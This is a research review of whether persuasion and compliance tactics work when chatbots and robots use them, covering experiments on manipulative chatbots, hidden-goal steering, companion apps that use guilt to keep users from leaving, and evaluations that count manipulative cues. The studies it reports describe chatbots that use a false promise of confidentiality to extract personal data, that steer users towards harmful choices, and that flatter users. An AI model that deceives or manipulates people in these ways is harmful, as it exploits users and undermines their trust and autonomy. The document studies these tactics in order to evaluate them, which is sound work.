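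Robots also have some authority. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes two studies in which a coach urged people to keep practising a tedious visual search task when they asked to stop. People obeyed a robot coach for up to 11 minutes, but they obeyed a human coach more. How human the robot looked made little difference, unlike in Second Life.

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* summarises a broader comparison, in which two small robots used ten compliance-gaining strategies to influence 200 people's answers in a guessing game. The strategies were about equally persuasive, and none clearly did better than a direct request, which was one of the ten. However, 200 people are too few to detect modest differences among ten strategies, and participants lost nothing by changing a guess.

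### Language models

Unlike scripted machines, language models can adapt a tactic to what the user has just written. To learn whether a tactic works when a language model uses it, a researcher has to assign the tactic at random.

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, come closest. They had 502 people each talk to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of instructions:

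- **Benign:** chat as usual.
- **Direct:** openly ask for personal information in every reply.
- **User benefits:** answer the user's question, then ask for personal information.
- **Reciprocal:** do the same, but also offer empathy, tell short stories about other people's experiences, validate the user's feelings and promise confidentiality.

The chatbots instructed to collect personal information got significantly more of it than the benign ones. Zhan and colleagues had expected the user-benefits version to collect the most, but conclude that the reciprocal version was the most effective. People also saw it as hardly more of a privacy risk than a benign chatbot. The trial measured what people typed rather than what they said they would be willing to share, although they may have invented some of the details.

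Despite its name, the reciprocal chatbot only loosely tests the reciprocity tactic. The user-benefits chatbot already does people a favour by giving them a useful answer before each request. The reciprocal chatbot adds warmth, other people's stories and a promise of secrecy, so any advantage it has over the user-benefits version must come from those additions, not from the favour. The promise of secrecy was also deceptive in the scenario the researchers were modelling, where the chatbot's operator collects the information for itself. An evaluator who recorded this conversation as "reciprocity" would miss that deception, which matters most on the judgement view.

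No published trial seems to have randomly assigned foot-in-the-door, door-in-the-face, low-ball, "even a penny will help" or the reminder of freedom to a language model talking with people. Companies could easily run such tests on their own users, and some may have done so without publishing. Most published experiments instead compare models with people. For example, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that donation appeals written by language models outperformed those written by humans. That is good evidence that a machine's words can move people to give, but it doesn't show which tactic, if any, was responsible.

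In a simple test of the tactic, the hospice's chatbot could ask a random half of its visitors to sign the petition before asking for $10, and ask the other half only for the $10. The hospice would then compare the share of each half that paid, counting people who refused to sign as part of the first half.

### When people know that the requester is an AI

Chatbots often carry a label saying what they are, and there is evidence that such labels reduce compliance. In a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues, AI callers were as good as proficient human callers at getting borrowers to renew a loan on attractive terms. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI callers' success rate fell by 80% when the call began by disclosing that the caller was an AI. Customers who heard this disclosure rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.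 Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt also note that in earlier studies, customers reacted negatively to chatbots when they knew they were chatbots.

Choi and colleagues studied a less welcome request, to repay an overdue loan. A Chinese lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first five days and others to human callers throughout. On the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment to an AI than to a human, and 18 points less likely to repay that day. They were also less likely to keep a promise made to an AI. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid about 1% less of the original late payment, even though human callers had taken over on the sixth day.

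The broken promises matter for the low-ball tactic, which depends on people sticking to an agreement after the terms get worse. If a promise to a machine feels less binding, the tactic should work less well for a chatbot than for a car salesman. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not think they owe moral duties to machines, or may find it less unpleasant to break a promise when only a machine is watching. The AI may also simply have handled the calls poorly, since its calls were 31 seconds shorter on average and its speech recognition dates from around 2021.

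More recent systems can be at least as persuasive as humans. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people went along with a language model's suggested answers 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders who had a financial incentive to succeed. This doesn't contradict the Chinese result, because agreeing to an answer is a much smaller request than repaying a debt. Only 49% of the people who were talking to a human realised it, and the rest thought they were talking to an AI. Since people can easily be wrong about who is making a request in text, only experiments that randomly vary whether the requester is labelled human or AI can show how that belief affects compliance.

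People may also be stricter with an AI when they think it is treating them badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites work by Dvorak and colleagues, in which people demanded a larger minimum share when a language model made the offer. It also cites Borthakur and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to reject a disadvantageous offer from an AI than from a human, even though rejecting it cost them money. A hotel chatbot that adds a fee after the user has agreed to a price might get a similar reaction.

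These results show how often people comply with an AI in general, but they show little about whether knowing that the requester is an AI protects people from a particular tactic. Testing that would require four groups, one for each combination of tactic or no tactic and AI label or no label. Suppose the label cuts agreement from 40% to 20% when the chatbot makes a plain request, and from 50% to 30% when it uses foot-in-the-door. People comply much less when they see the label, but the tactic adds ten percentage points with or without it.

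The table covers the first tactics on the literature's standard list, plus authority. "No test found" may only mean that nobody has published one.

| Tactic | Most advanced machine tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Language model, but mixed with empathy and reassurance | People disclosed more personal information |
| Foot-in-the-door | Simpler machines only (robot, scripted chatbot) | More agreement, though excluding refusals may explain the chatbot result |
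| Door-in-the-face | Simpler machines only (scripted robot) | No advantage over a plain request |
| Authority | Simpler machines only (robot) | People obeyed, but less than they obeyed a human |
| Low-ball | No test found | |
| That's-not-all | No test found | |
| "Even a penny will help" | No test found | |
| "But you are free" | No test found | |
| Disrupt-then-reframe | No test found | |

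## Does counting tactics predict what happens to people?

Several large datasets now let researchers check whether conversations with more tactics change people more, and most show a weak link or none. If the link were strong, developers could use tactic labels in place of most human studies.

### Three times as many cues, similar outcomes

Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to a direct test. It included nine studies on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. About a third of them, chosen at random, read the slanted flip cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of these people, the model was also instructed to use manipulative cues.

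The researchers counted cues only in the public policy conversations, because they had checked their LLM judge only on that topic. The table gives the public policy results, with outcomes calculated from the published counts.

| | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal, told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | Not applicable | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Moved at least halfway to full agreement with their own side | 47% | 55% | 56% |
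| Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave up some of their bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |

When the model was told to use cues, the share of replies containing one more than tripled, but the outcomes barely changed. None of the four differences between the last two columns is statistically significant, though a modest effect is still possible. For switching sides, the data are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 10.

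The instruction made more difference on other topics. In health, 55% of people switched to the supplement the model was promoting when its instructions called for cues, compared with 41% when it had only the goal. In finance, 49% moved further towards the fund they already preferred, compared with 42%. Across all three topics, the instruction made a significant difference to three of the 12 outcomes. Those three were beliefs or preferences, not actions such as signing or paying.

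Cues may not explain the result in health, where nobody counted them. The model with only a hidden goal did worse there than the flip cards, which got 46% of people to switch. The researchers suspect that its safety training made it dull on health topics. Participants rated the model more knowledgeable and helpful when its instructions called for cues, so those instructions may simply have produced a better conversation.

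In the public policy conversations, the researchers also found that people changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned a group or cast doubt on information from people and institutions around them. These results correct a data-filtering error the researchers found in their original analysis, but many summaries still repeat the superseded version. The researchers did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so one or two may be due to chance. King adds that the study took place in a controlled setting and its results don't necessarily predict what happens elsewhere.

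### How far to trust the cue counts

The counts are only as accurate as the LLM judge that produced them. To check the judge, the researchers had university professors label clear examples of replies with and without each cue. The judge's labels matched the professors' 95% of the time.

A harder check used replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it included many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply. The judge's accuracy was only 57%, and people confirmed about 70% of the cues it reported.

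The researchers then asked experts to label a small number of these harder replies. The experts hardly agreed with either the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15) or the lay people (−0.05). The researchers still take the higher agreement with the judge as a sign that it applies a fairly stable standard.

The judge can therefore find blatant cues, but its labels for subtle ones are doubtful. Random labelling errors pull a correlation towards zero, so they could mostly hide a real link between a cue and belief change. The comparison between the two sets of instructions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random and didn't need the judge to measure the outcomes.

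### Manipulation detectors and belief change

Shen and colleagues found that existing manipulation detectors predicted belief change poorly. The table gives the main correlations for their 1,035 conversations, which GPT-4o scored using prompts from earlier work.

| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with size of belief change |
|---|---|
| How persuasive the chatbot was overall, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
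| Whether it used any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Its truthfulness, authenticity and fairness, averaged | −0.021 |
| Whether it was truthful | 0.007 |
| Whether it was manipulative, with a prompt made for courtroom transcripts | 0.039 |
| Whether it was manipulative, with a prompt made for film dialogue | −0.022 |

Only the overall rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with belief change. The score for unethical strategies is the closest to a count of tactics. With this many conversations, the data are hard to reconcile with a correlation above about 0.04 between that score and belief change.

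This test measured the size of the change, regardless of direction. Someone whom a guilt trip pushed 20 points away from the chatbot's goal counted the same as someone it moved 20 points closer, but direction matters for predicting successful influence. When direction was included, the overall persuasiveness rating still had a small correlation with change (0.095).

Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the change in a person's rating directly. Four models read each conversation and the person's initial rating, then estimated the final rating. Their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

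This is a real improvement, but the comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are. Their inputs included the initial rating, which helps because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. The inputs also included the user's own replies, and users who write "that's a good point, maybe I should" reveal how their rating will change. Even so, the best model's typical error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, while a model that predicted the average change for everyone would have had a typical error of about 22.

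### Guilt and reciprocity in donation conversations

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* examines whether people gave away real money after another person tried to persuade them. It uses 1,017 conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected by randomly assigning one participant to persuade the other to give part of their pay to Save the Children. Just over half of the people who heard the appeal donated.

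| Strategy | Donated when the persuader used it | Donated when the persuader did not |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 32.7% | 56.0% |
| Reciprocity | 72.2% | 52.2% |
| Commitment and consistency | 63.5% | 51.2% |

Guilt was the only strategy with a significant link to fewer donations. (The two papers report very different average gifts for the same conversations, $0.35 and $2.17, so it is safer to look only at whether people gave.)

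Together, the strategy categories predicted little about who donated. A statistical model based on them had a pseudo R-squared of 0.015, which measures how much better it fit than a model that gives every conversation the same chance of ending in a donation. Loosely speaking, the categories explained 1.5% of the variation. Given one conversation that ended in a donation and one that didn't, the model would correctly identify which was which 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the other person's tone and interest during the conversation raised the pseudo R-squared to 0.082.

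Even with a low figure like this, some strategies may strongly affect the people who hear them, because a strategy that few persuaders use can't explain much of the overall variation. Donations were 23 percentage points less common when persuaders used guilt, but the correlation was only −.14 because just a tenth of the conversations contained guilt. If half had contained it and the gap had stayed the same, the correlation would have been about −.23.

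### Why these correlations can mislead

Guilt may put donors off, but the persuaders chose their strategies as they went along, and some probably turned to guilt because the other person was already refusing.

The timing of guilt appeals fits this explanation, because a persuader who waits until the end to try guilt has usually heard several excuses by then. When the persuader first used guilt early in the conversation, 46% of people donated, compared with 34% when it first appeared in the middle and 16% when it first appeared late. Only the figure for late guilt differs significantly from the 56% who donated in conversations without guilt.

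Reciprocity may have the opposite problem. In the paper's example, a persuader offers to match a donation in a turn that begins "That's great!" The other person had presumably just agreed to give, in which case the agreement led to the offer rather than resulting from it.

Suppose 1,000 people chat with volunteers from the hospice. Half are willing to give and half are reluctant. The volunteers use guilt with one in ten of the willing people and half of the reluctant ones, and the guilt has no effect on anyone.

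| | Donated after guilt | Donated without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people | 40 of 50 (80%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| Reluctant people | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Everyone | 90 of 300 (30%) | 410 of 700 (59%) |

Guilt has no effect in either group, yet in the bottom row it appears to lower the giving rate by 29 percentage points. Even if guilt had raised giving among reluctant people from 20% to 30%, only 38% of all those who heard it would have given. An analyst who saw only the totals would then advise the volunteers to stop using a tactic that worked.

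Researchers can try to correct for this by comparing people who were equally willing. In the donation conversations, guilt appeals were still associated with fewer donations after the researchers adjusted for the other person's tone and interest. But they measured tone and interest over the whole conversation, so the guilt appeal may already have affected both. It would be better to measure willingness before the conversation, but the dataset doesn't include that.

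Language models raise the same difficulty, because they also adapt to what the user says. If Gemini appealed to fear when people resisted, fear would be associated with less change, regardless of its actual effect. Resistance may also prolong a conversation, which gives the model more chances to use a cue.

A developer deciding whether to train a model not to use guilt needs to know what guilt does to people. If she only wants tactic counts to give an early warning, a correlation would be enough, provided it was strong and held up with new models, but the correlations found so far are weak. In the DeepMind study, some are even negative, with people whose transcripts were full of appeals to fear and guilt changing less, if anything.

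Developers mostly want to compare models, but these correlations compare conversations. The DeepMind study tested one model, and Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o for their main study. Models with high cue rates may still change people more than models with low ones, even if cue counts do little to predict which users a particular model will influence.

### Assigning the strategy at random

Random assignment keeps reluctant people from skewing the comparison between strategies, because each strategy is used on about the same share of them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK, and randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. Most prompts described a strategy from research on political persuasion, but a basic one just told the model to be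 as persuasive as possible.

The basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A prompt to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points. No other strategy beat the basic prompt by more than 1.37 points, and two did worse: moral reframing, which links an issue to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before arguing. In the first experiment, over a third of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

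The number of factual claims did predict opinion change. Prompts that led models to make more of these claims tended to be more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76, although the uncertainty interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. But when a 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts.

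*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether giving a manipulative chatbot a list of tactics makes it more effective. The 233 participants faced hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They talked to a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, or one with the same goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology.

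| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two purchase figures, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

The hidden goal had a large effect, and the list added nothing detectable. However, each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of ten percentage points from the list. The chatbot without the list also used tactics. Its instructions told it to consider the user's personality and vulnerabilities and then pick a strategy, and a language model can come up with tactics such as flattery without a list. The experiment therefore suggests that a model can manipulate people without being given a list of tactics from psychology,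 but it can't show what would happen if the model used no tactics.

Among people deciding about purchases, 29% of those who talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who talked to the chatbot with only the hidden goal. These are small numbers of people, but standard sales tactics are plausibly easier to notice.

### Signing a real petition

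Most of these experiments measured opinions or hypothetical choices rather than compliance. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, 9,950 people in the UK talked to recent models about either a neutral topic or a petition. The researchers randomly assigned eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each.

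One strategy, "commitment escalation", draws on Freedman and Fraser's work. The model leads the user from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge, so that signing seems like the consistent thing to do. This strategy raised signing by 20.6 percentage points compared with the neutral conversation. The most effective strategy, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7 points, and the least effective, which relied on facts about the issue, raised it by 16.2.

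The differences between strategies were larger than chance would explain, but much smaller than the difference between any kind of persuasive conversation and a neutral one. An evaluator who could tell that a chatbot was trying to get people to sign would therefore have most of the information she needed, and identifying the strategy would add a little.

The result for facts is more surprising, because a similar prompt was the best at changing opinions in 2025 and among the best at changing them here. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a strategy changed people's support for a petition and how much it increased signing (r = .18). With only eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.6 to .8, so this doesn't show that the two are unrelated. In both experiments, though, conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who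 didn't already support the petition, and mostly increased signing among people who did.

A tactic that gets supporters to act may therefore look useless in a study of beliefs. Shen and colleagues measured belief ratings, so their results could miss such a tactic's effect. A detector that can't predict belief change might still predict whether people sign or pay, although nobody seems to have tested this.

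### Is this a fair test of compliance tactics?

People who favour tested tactics can reply that we should expect small effects, given the older literature. Door-in-the-face has an average r of .14 for verbal compliance. In the donation conversations, a single tactic with that correlation would produce a pseudo R-squared of about 0.014, almost the same as the figure that looks disappointing.

This point is valid but limited. The 0.015 figure covers nine categories together, not one tactic, and nine categories unrelated to donations would be expected to reach about 0.006 by chance. If several of the categories worked as well as door-in-the-face and persuaders used them often, the total should have been clearly higher.

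Their better reply is that these studies hardly tested the classic tactics:

- In the donation conversations, the main labelling model found foot-in-the-door in 45 of 10,600 turns, door-in-the-face in 17 and scarcity in two.
- Of the eight cues in the DeepMind study, only pressure to conform and false urgency or scarcity are close to Cialdini's principles.
- The 2025 experiment on political opinions included a strategy based on social norms, but none of the tactics that use two requests.
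- Commitment escalation resembles foot-in-the-door, but the user makes a series of verbal commitments instead of doing a small favour.

The petition experiment also had no group in which the model simply asked people to sign, so the 20.6 points measure the effect of the whole conversation. Most of that effect might come from explaining the petition and asking people to sign it, and little or none from the escalating commitments.

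So the classic tactics may well work when a chatbot uses them, but that would not justify replacing studies of people with a count of tactics. A mild appeal to guilt and a devastating one each add one to the count, and so do tactics that may weaken each other. Anyone who wants to use counts this way has to show that they predict outcomes, and most of the evidence so far suggests they don't.

### An experiment that would settle it

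A better experiment would combine the petition study's random assignment and real outcome with the plain request that compliance researchers use as a control. The hospice could run one with its chatbot. Before each chat, a computer would randomly assign the visitor to a group. The chatbot would give every visitor the same facts about the night nurses and end by asking for $10. One group would get only this plain request, and each of the other groups would get it with one tactic added. Fixed wording for each tactic would stop the model from dropping it or adding others.

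The hospice would then compare how many people in each group paid, keeping those who left early or refused a preliminary request in their group's total. Before the chat starts, it should ask visitors how willing they are to give, so researchers can see whether a tactic works mainly on reluctant people.

Afterwards, a judge who doesn't know which group each transcript came from would label the tactics. If the judge finds a tactic in most of its group's transcripts, and that group pays more than the plain-request group, the label helps predict payment. If the judge finds the tactic but payments don't rise, the label is accurate but doesn't help predict payment. If payments rise but the judge misses the tactic, the labelling needs to be improved.

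The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares who pay with and without the tactic. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. An r of .14 could mean that 57% pay with the tactic and 43% without it. Then

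n = 7.85 × (0.2451 + 0.2451) / 0.14² ≈ 196

or about 200 people per group. The table gives rounded figures for this and some harder questions.

| Question | People per group | Groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one tactic work, if r = .14? | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Does one tactic work, if r = .08, the average for door-in-the-face on behaviour? | 610 | 2 | 1,220 |
| Which of eight tactics work, if r = .14 for each, with a correction for eight tests? | 320 | 9 | 2,880 |
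| Does telling people that the requester is an AI halve an effect of r = .14? | 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 |

Few visitors to a charity's website donate, so the hospice could need more people in each group. If only 5% donate after a plain request, and the tactic multiplies the odds of donating by 1.76 (the odds ratio for 57% against 43%), about 8.5% would donate with the tactic. The hospice would then need about 810 people per group instead of 200.

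A hospice might take months to get that many visitors, but AI researchers could recruit that many participants quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues collected data from 9,950 people in under two weeks for their second experiment, and that sample would have been large enough for any row of the table.

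## What the catalogues and the current tests leave out

An experiment like the hospice's can test only the tactics that someone thought to include. Evaluations of AI systems mostly leave out the classic compliance tactics, and the researchers who tested those tactics never studied some of the ways AI systems influence people.

### Evaluation categories and classic tactics

The table matches the eight cues from the Google DeepMind study with the nearest entry in the compliance literature.

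| DeepMind cue | Nearest entry in the compliance literature |
|---|---|
| Social conformity pressure | Social proof |
| False urgency or scarcity | Scarcity |
| False promises | "Promise" in Marwell and Schmitt's list; arguably low-ball, if the requester knew that the first terms wouldn't hold |
| Appeal to guilt | "Moral appeal" in Marwell and Schmitt's list |
| Appeal to fear | "Threat" in Marwell and Schmitt's list, loosely |
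| Othering and maligning | None |
| Doubt in environment | None |
| Doubt in perception | None |

Compliance researchers have run experiments on social proof and scarcity. The matches for promises, guilt and fear come mainly from Marwell and Schmitt's questionnaire, which didn't measure whether a message works. The last three cues have no counterpart, probably because the literature is mostly about ordinary favours, such as giving to a hospice, where the person asking has little reason to tell someone that his memory is failing.

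Matching in the other direction leaves more gaps. The next table adds CogManip, DarkBench and a list from Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, who derived eight deceptive strategies from 3,360 arguments written by language models. A blank means that no category fits. (Another benchmark, ChatbotManip, covers eight strategies in four everyday settings, according to Yue and colleagues.)

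| Classic tactic | DeepMind cues | CogManip | DarkBench | Yeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | | | | |
| Door-in-the-face | | Feint & Bait, loosely | | |
| Low-ball | False promises, at a stretch | Feint & Bait, loosely | | |
| A favour before the request | | | | |
| "Even a penny will help" | | | | |
| "But you are free" | | Strategic Sandbagging, if the model only pretends to be neutral | | |
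| Social proof | Social conformity pressure | | | Appeal to social norms |
| Authority | | Authority Faking | | Authority misuse |
| Scarcity | False urgency or scarcity | False Urgency | | |
| Liking | | Sycophancy Feed | User retention | |

In CogManip, Feint & Bait means pretending to concede a side issue, or making a false promise, to hide the real aim. This resembles door-in-the-face, but it doesn't require the user to have refused anything. The judge also checks the model's written reasoning, which an outside evaluator often can't see, for a plan to concede.

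Feint & Bait was rare, but each extra point on its 10-point scale was associated with a 0.12 drop in the simulated user's resistance (measured from 0 to 1). That is twice the drop for emotional blackmail. However, Yue and colleagues had told the simulated user to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant hit one of its weaknesses, so some loss of resistance was part of the instructions.

Some of the blanks in the table are reasonable, since a test for manipulation shouldn't penalise a chatbot for mentioning that small gifts are welcome. The omission of low-ball is more serious. A hotel chatbot could politely hide a fee until the user has agreed, without using guilt, fear or urgency, and be marked for none of the DeepMind cues unless the judge interpreted "false promises" broadly enough to cover the price.

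### What developers report testing

When developers publish a new model, they describe their own tests in a report called a system card or model card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, includes a test in which the model runs an influence campaign. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarizes the test as Anthropic first introduced it, describes a simulated social media platform with moderation and opposition. In one scenario, the model runs a fake grassroots campaign to suppress votes.

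A variant of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets were simulated. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the card for the next version, released in November, also has a section on influence campaigns.

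A model could be good at running such a campaign and never pressure the person it is talking to. Anthropic has other tests for how its models treat users. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. It makes sense to measure both, because training a model only to flatter less could make it put people down.

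Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro used the DeepMind study with human participants to report how much people changed. Akbulut and colleagues later added the counts of manipulative cues. They also cite OpenAI and Meta documents that mention manipulation or related ideas.

None of the tests described here sorts influence by compliance tactic, so a user couldn't learn from them whether a model tends to raise a price after she agrees.

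### Influence that the older experiments did not cover

In CogManip's 13,000 conversations, flattery and exaggerated empathy averaged more than 3 out of 10, which put them among the three most common of the 15 strategies. Agreeing with a user's mistake averaged less than 1. The flattery and empathy scores may be too high, because Yue and colleagues told the judge that even one extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation.

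People may not notice flattery or object to it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 participants pairs of replies in 11 scenarios. One reply in each pair contained a dark pattern and the other was neutral. Participants readily noticed fake authority and intrusive questions, but often accepted flattery and long-windedness as normal chatbot behaviour.

**Selective and uncertain information.** A typical compliance experiment changes only the way of asking and keeps the facts about the cause the same, but Yeo and colleagues changed the information itself. They had 602 people rate their agreement with claims on ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and space tourism, before and after reading an argument of 250 to 300 words. Each participant saw only one type of argument. The table shows how often people moved in the argument's direction for the four strategies that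 did significantly better against people's existing views.

| Strategy | What the argument does | Supported the reader's view | Opposed the reader's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or picks them selectively | 35.2% | 69.7% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and challenges critics to disprove it | 28.2% | 57.3% |
| Authority misuse | Cites fake or irrelevant experts | 27.0% | 39.7% |
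| Topic manipulation | Attacks a distorted version of the other side | 27.3% | 39.0% |

The last two columns differ partly because a reader who already agrees strongly has little room to move further. A fairer comparison is with the control group, whose arguments contained only true facts. When the argument opposed the reader's view, information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed opinions significantly more than the true facts did. Yeo and colleagues chose topics on which many people were neutral, so the same arguments would probably do less to change opinions on abortion.

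Doubting the details didn't always protect people from persuasion. In a follow-up with ten participants who thought aloud, one called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still found the general claim possible. Another doubted the figures but still moved from strong opposition to neutral.

These strategies are hard to label from a transcript. A judge has to check a statistic to learn that it is invented, and a reply that leaves out an inconvenient fact may contain no false sentences. This gap is serious because the number of factual claims was one of the better predictors of opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments.

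**Tailoring to a profile.** A compliance experiment gives everyone in a group the same words, so it measures the tactic's average effect. Suppose "even a penny will help" raises giving by 20 percentage points among half of the hospice's visitors and lowers it by 10 among the rest, while the reminder of freedom does the reverse. An experiment would show an average gain of 5 points for each tactic, but a chatbot that could tell the two groups apart would gain 20 points by using the tactic that works on each.

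It isn't clear that chatbots can persuade people more effectively by tailoring messages to them. Akbulut and colleagues describe conflicting results. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects in 2025. The two studies tailored messages differently, which may partly explain the disagreement.

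**Prolonging use.** In DarkBench, Kran and colleagues use "user retention" to mean attempts to build a false sense of friendship. They found it in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, with rates ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. Despite the category's name, the benchmark doesn't measure whether anyone stays longer.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did measure this in companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or emotional support. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps, ending each with a goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used at least one manipulative tactic, such as a guilt appeal. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used none.

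The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye, and got one of six replies.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| She wants "to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| She grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| She complains that she didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
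| She says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| She says she exists only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |

De Freitas and colleagues report up to 14 times more engagement, but that figure describes the number of messages, while time spent rose about sixfold. Part of the rise in messages is almost automatic, because a person who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to write back. Still, every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation significantly longer than a friendly goodbye did.

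### Old tactics under new names?

Someone who favours the classic catalogue could object that much of this is old. The appeal to social norms in Yeo and colleagues' list is social proof, and their "authority misuse" category includes the fake experts that researchers had already studied in advertisements. If the other tactics also match older ones, evaluators should use the existing labels, which have at least some experiments behind them.

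The companion apps are a good test, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt when Jessie replied. Guilt didn't explain the extra engagement after any of the replies, even "I exist solely for you", which an evaluator would probably label a guilt appeal. Curiosity explained it when Jessie had one more thing to say. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies. It didn't explain the extra time, apparently because people wrote back briefly to object. Many others were being polite. Among 250 people who kept writing, about 43% replied courteously and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

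The old label would therefore have pointed to the wrong explanation, at least for a first conversation. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually needs a closer relationship, so people who have talked to a companion for a year may react differently. Participants also rated their feelings only after the chat and may not have remembered them accurately.

The pique technique (asking for an odd amount) also seems to rely on curiosity, but the old catalogue doesn't cover the app's timing. The app waits for a sign that the user wants to leave and then gives her a reason to stay. An evaluator who wants to find this tactic needs a label for it, even if the psychology behind it is familiar.

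Flattery seems easier to classify with the classic catalogue. Cialdini's principle of liking covers a salesman who praises a customer before asking her to buy, and it also fits well when a chatbot praises a user's essay and then suggests a paid subscription.

Suppose a user describes a plan to put her savings into a friend's restaurant, and the chatbot calls it brilliant. The chatbot hasn't asked her for anything, so there is no compliance rate to measure. The harm, if there is any, is that she becomes more confident in a bad plan or doesn't ask anyone else.

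CogManip counts flattery only when the model's reasoning shows that it serves some goal, which is close to a salesman's flattery. DarkBench's sycophancy category covers dishonest agreement that reinforces what the user already believes, whether or not a request follows. Evaluators also need a category like DarkBench's, but compliance experiments can't supply an effect size for it.

### One brief request and months of conversation

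Even where an old label fits, its published effect comes from a very different setting. The table compares typical cases.

| | Compliance experiments | AI use | AI tests with human participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One or two brief encounters | Sometimes months of conversation | Usually one sitting |
| Requester | A stranger | A system that the user may consult daily and that may remember her | Usually an unfamiliar chatbot |
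| Stakes | A few dollars, a signature or an afternoon | Sometimes savings, health or a relationship | An opinion, a small bonus or a few minutes |
| Approach | The same script for everyone in a group | Can change with each reply and each user | Often changes within a conversation |

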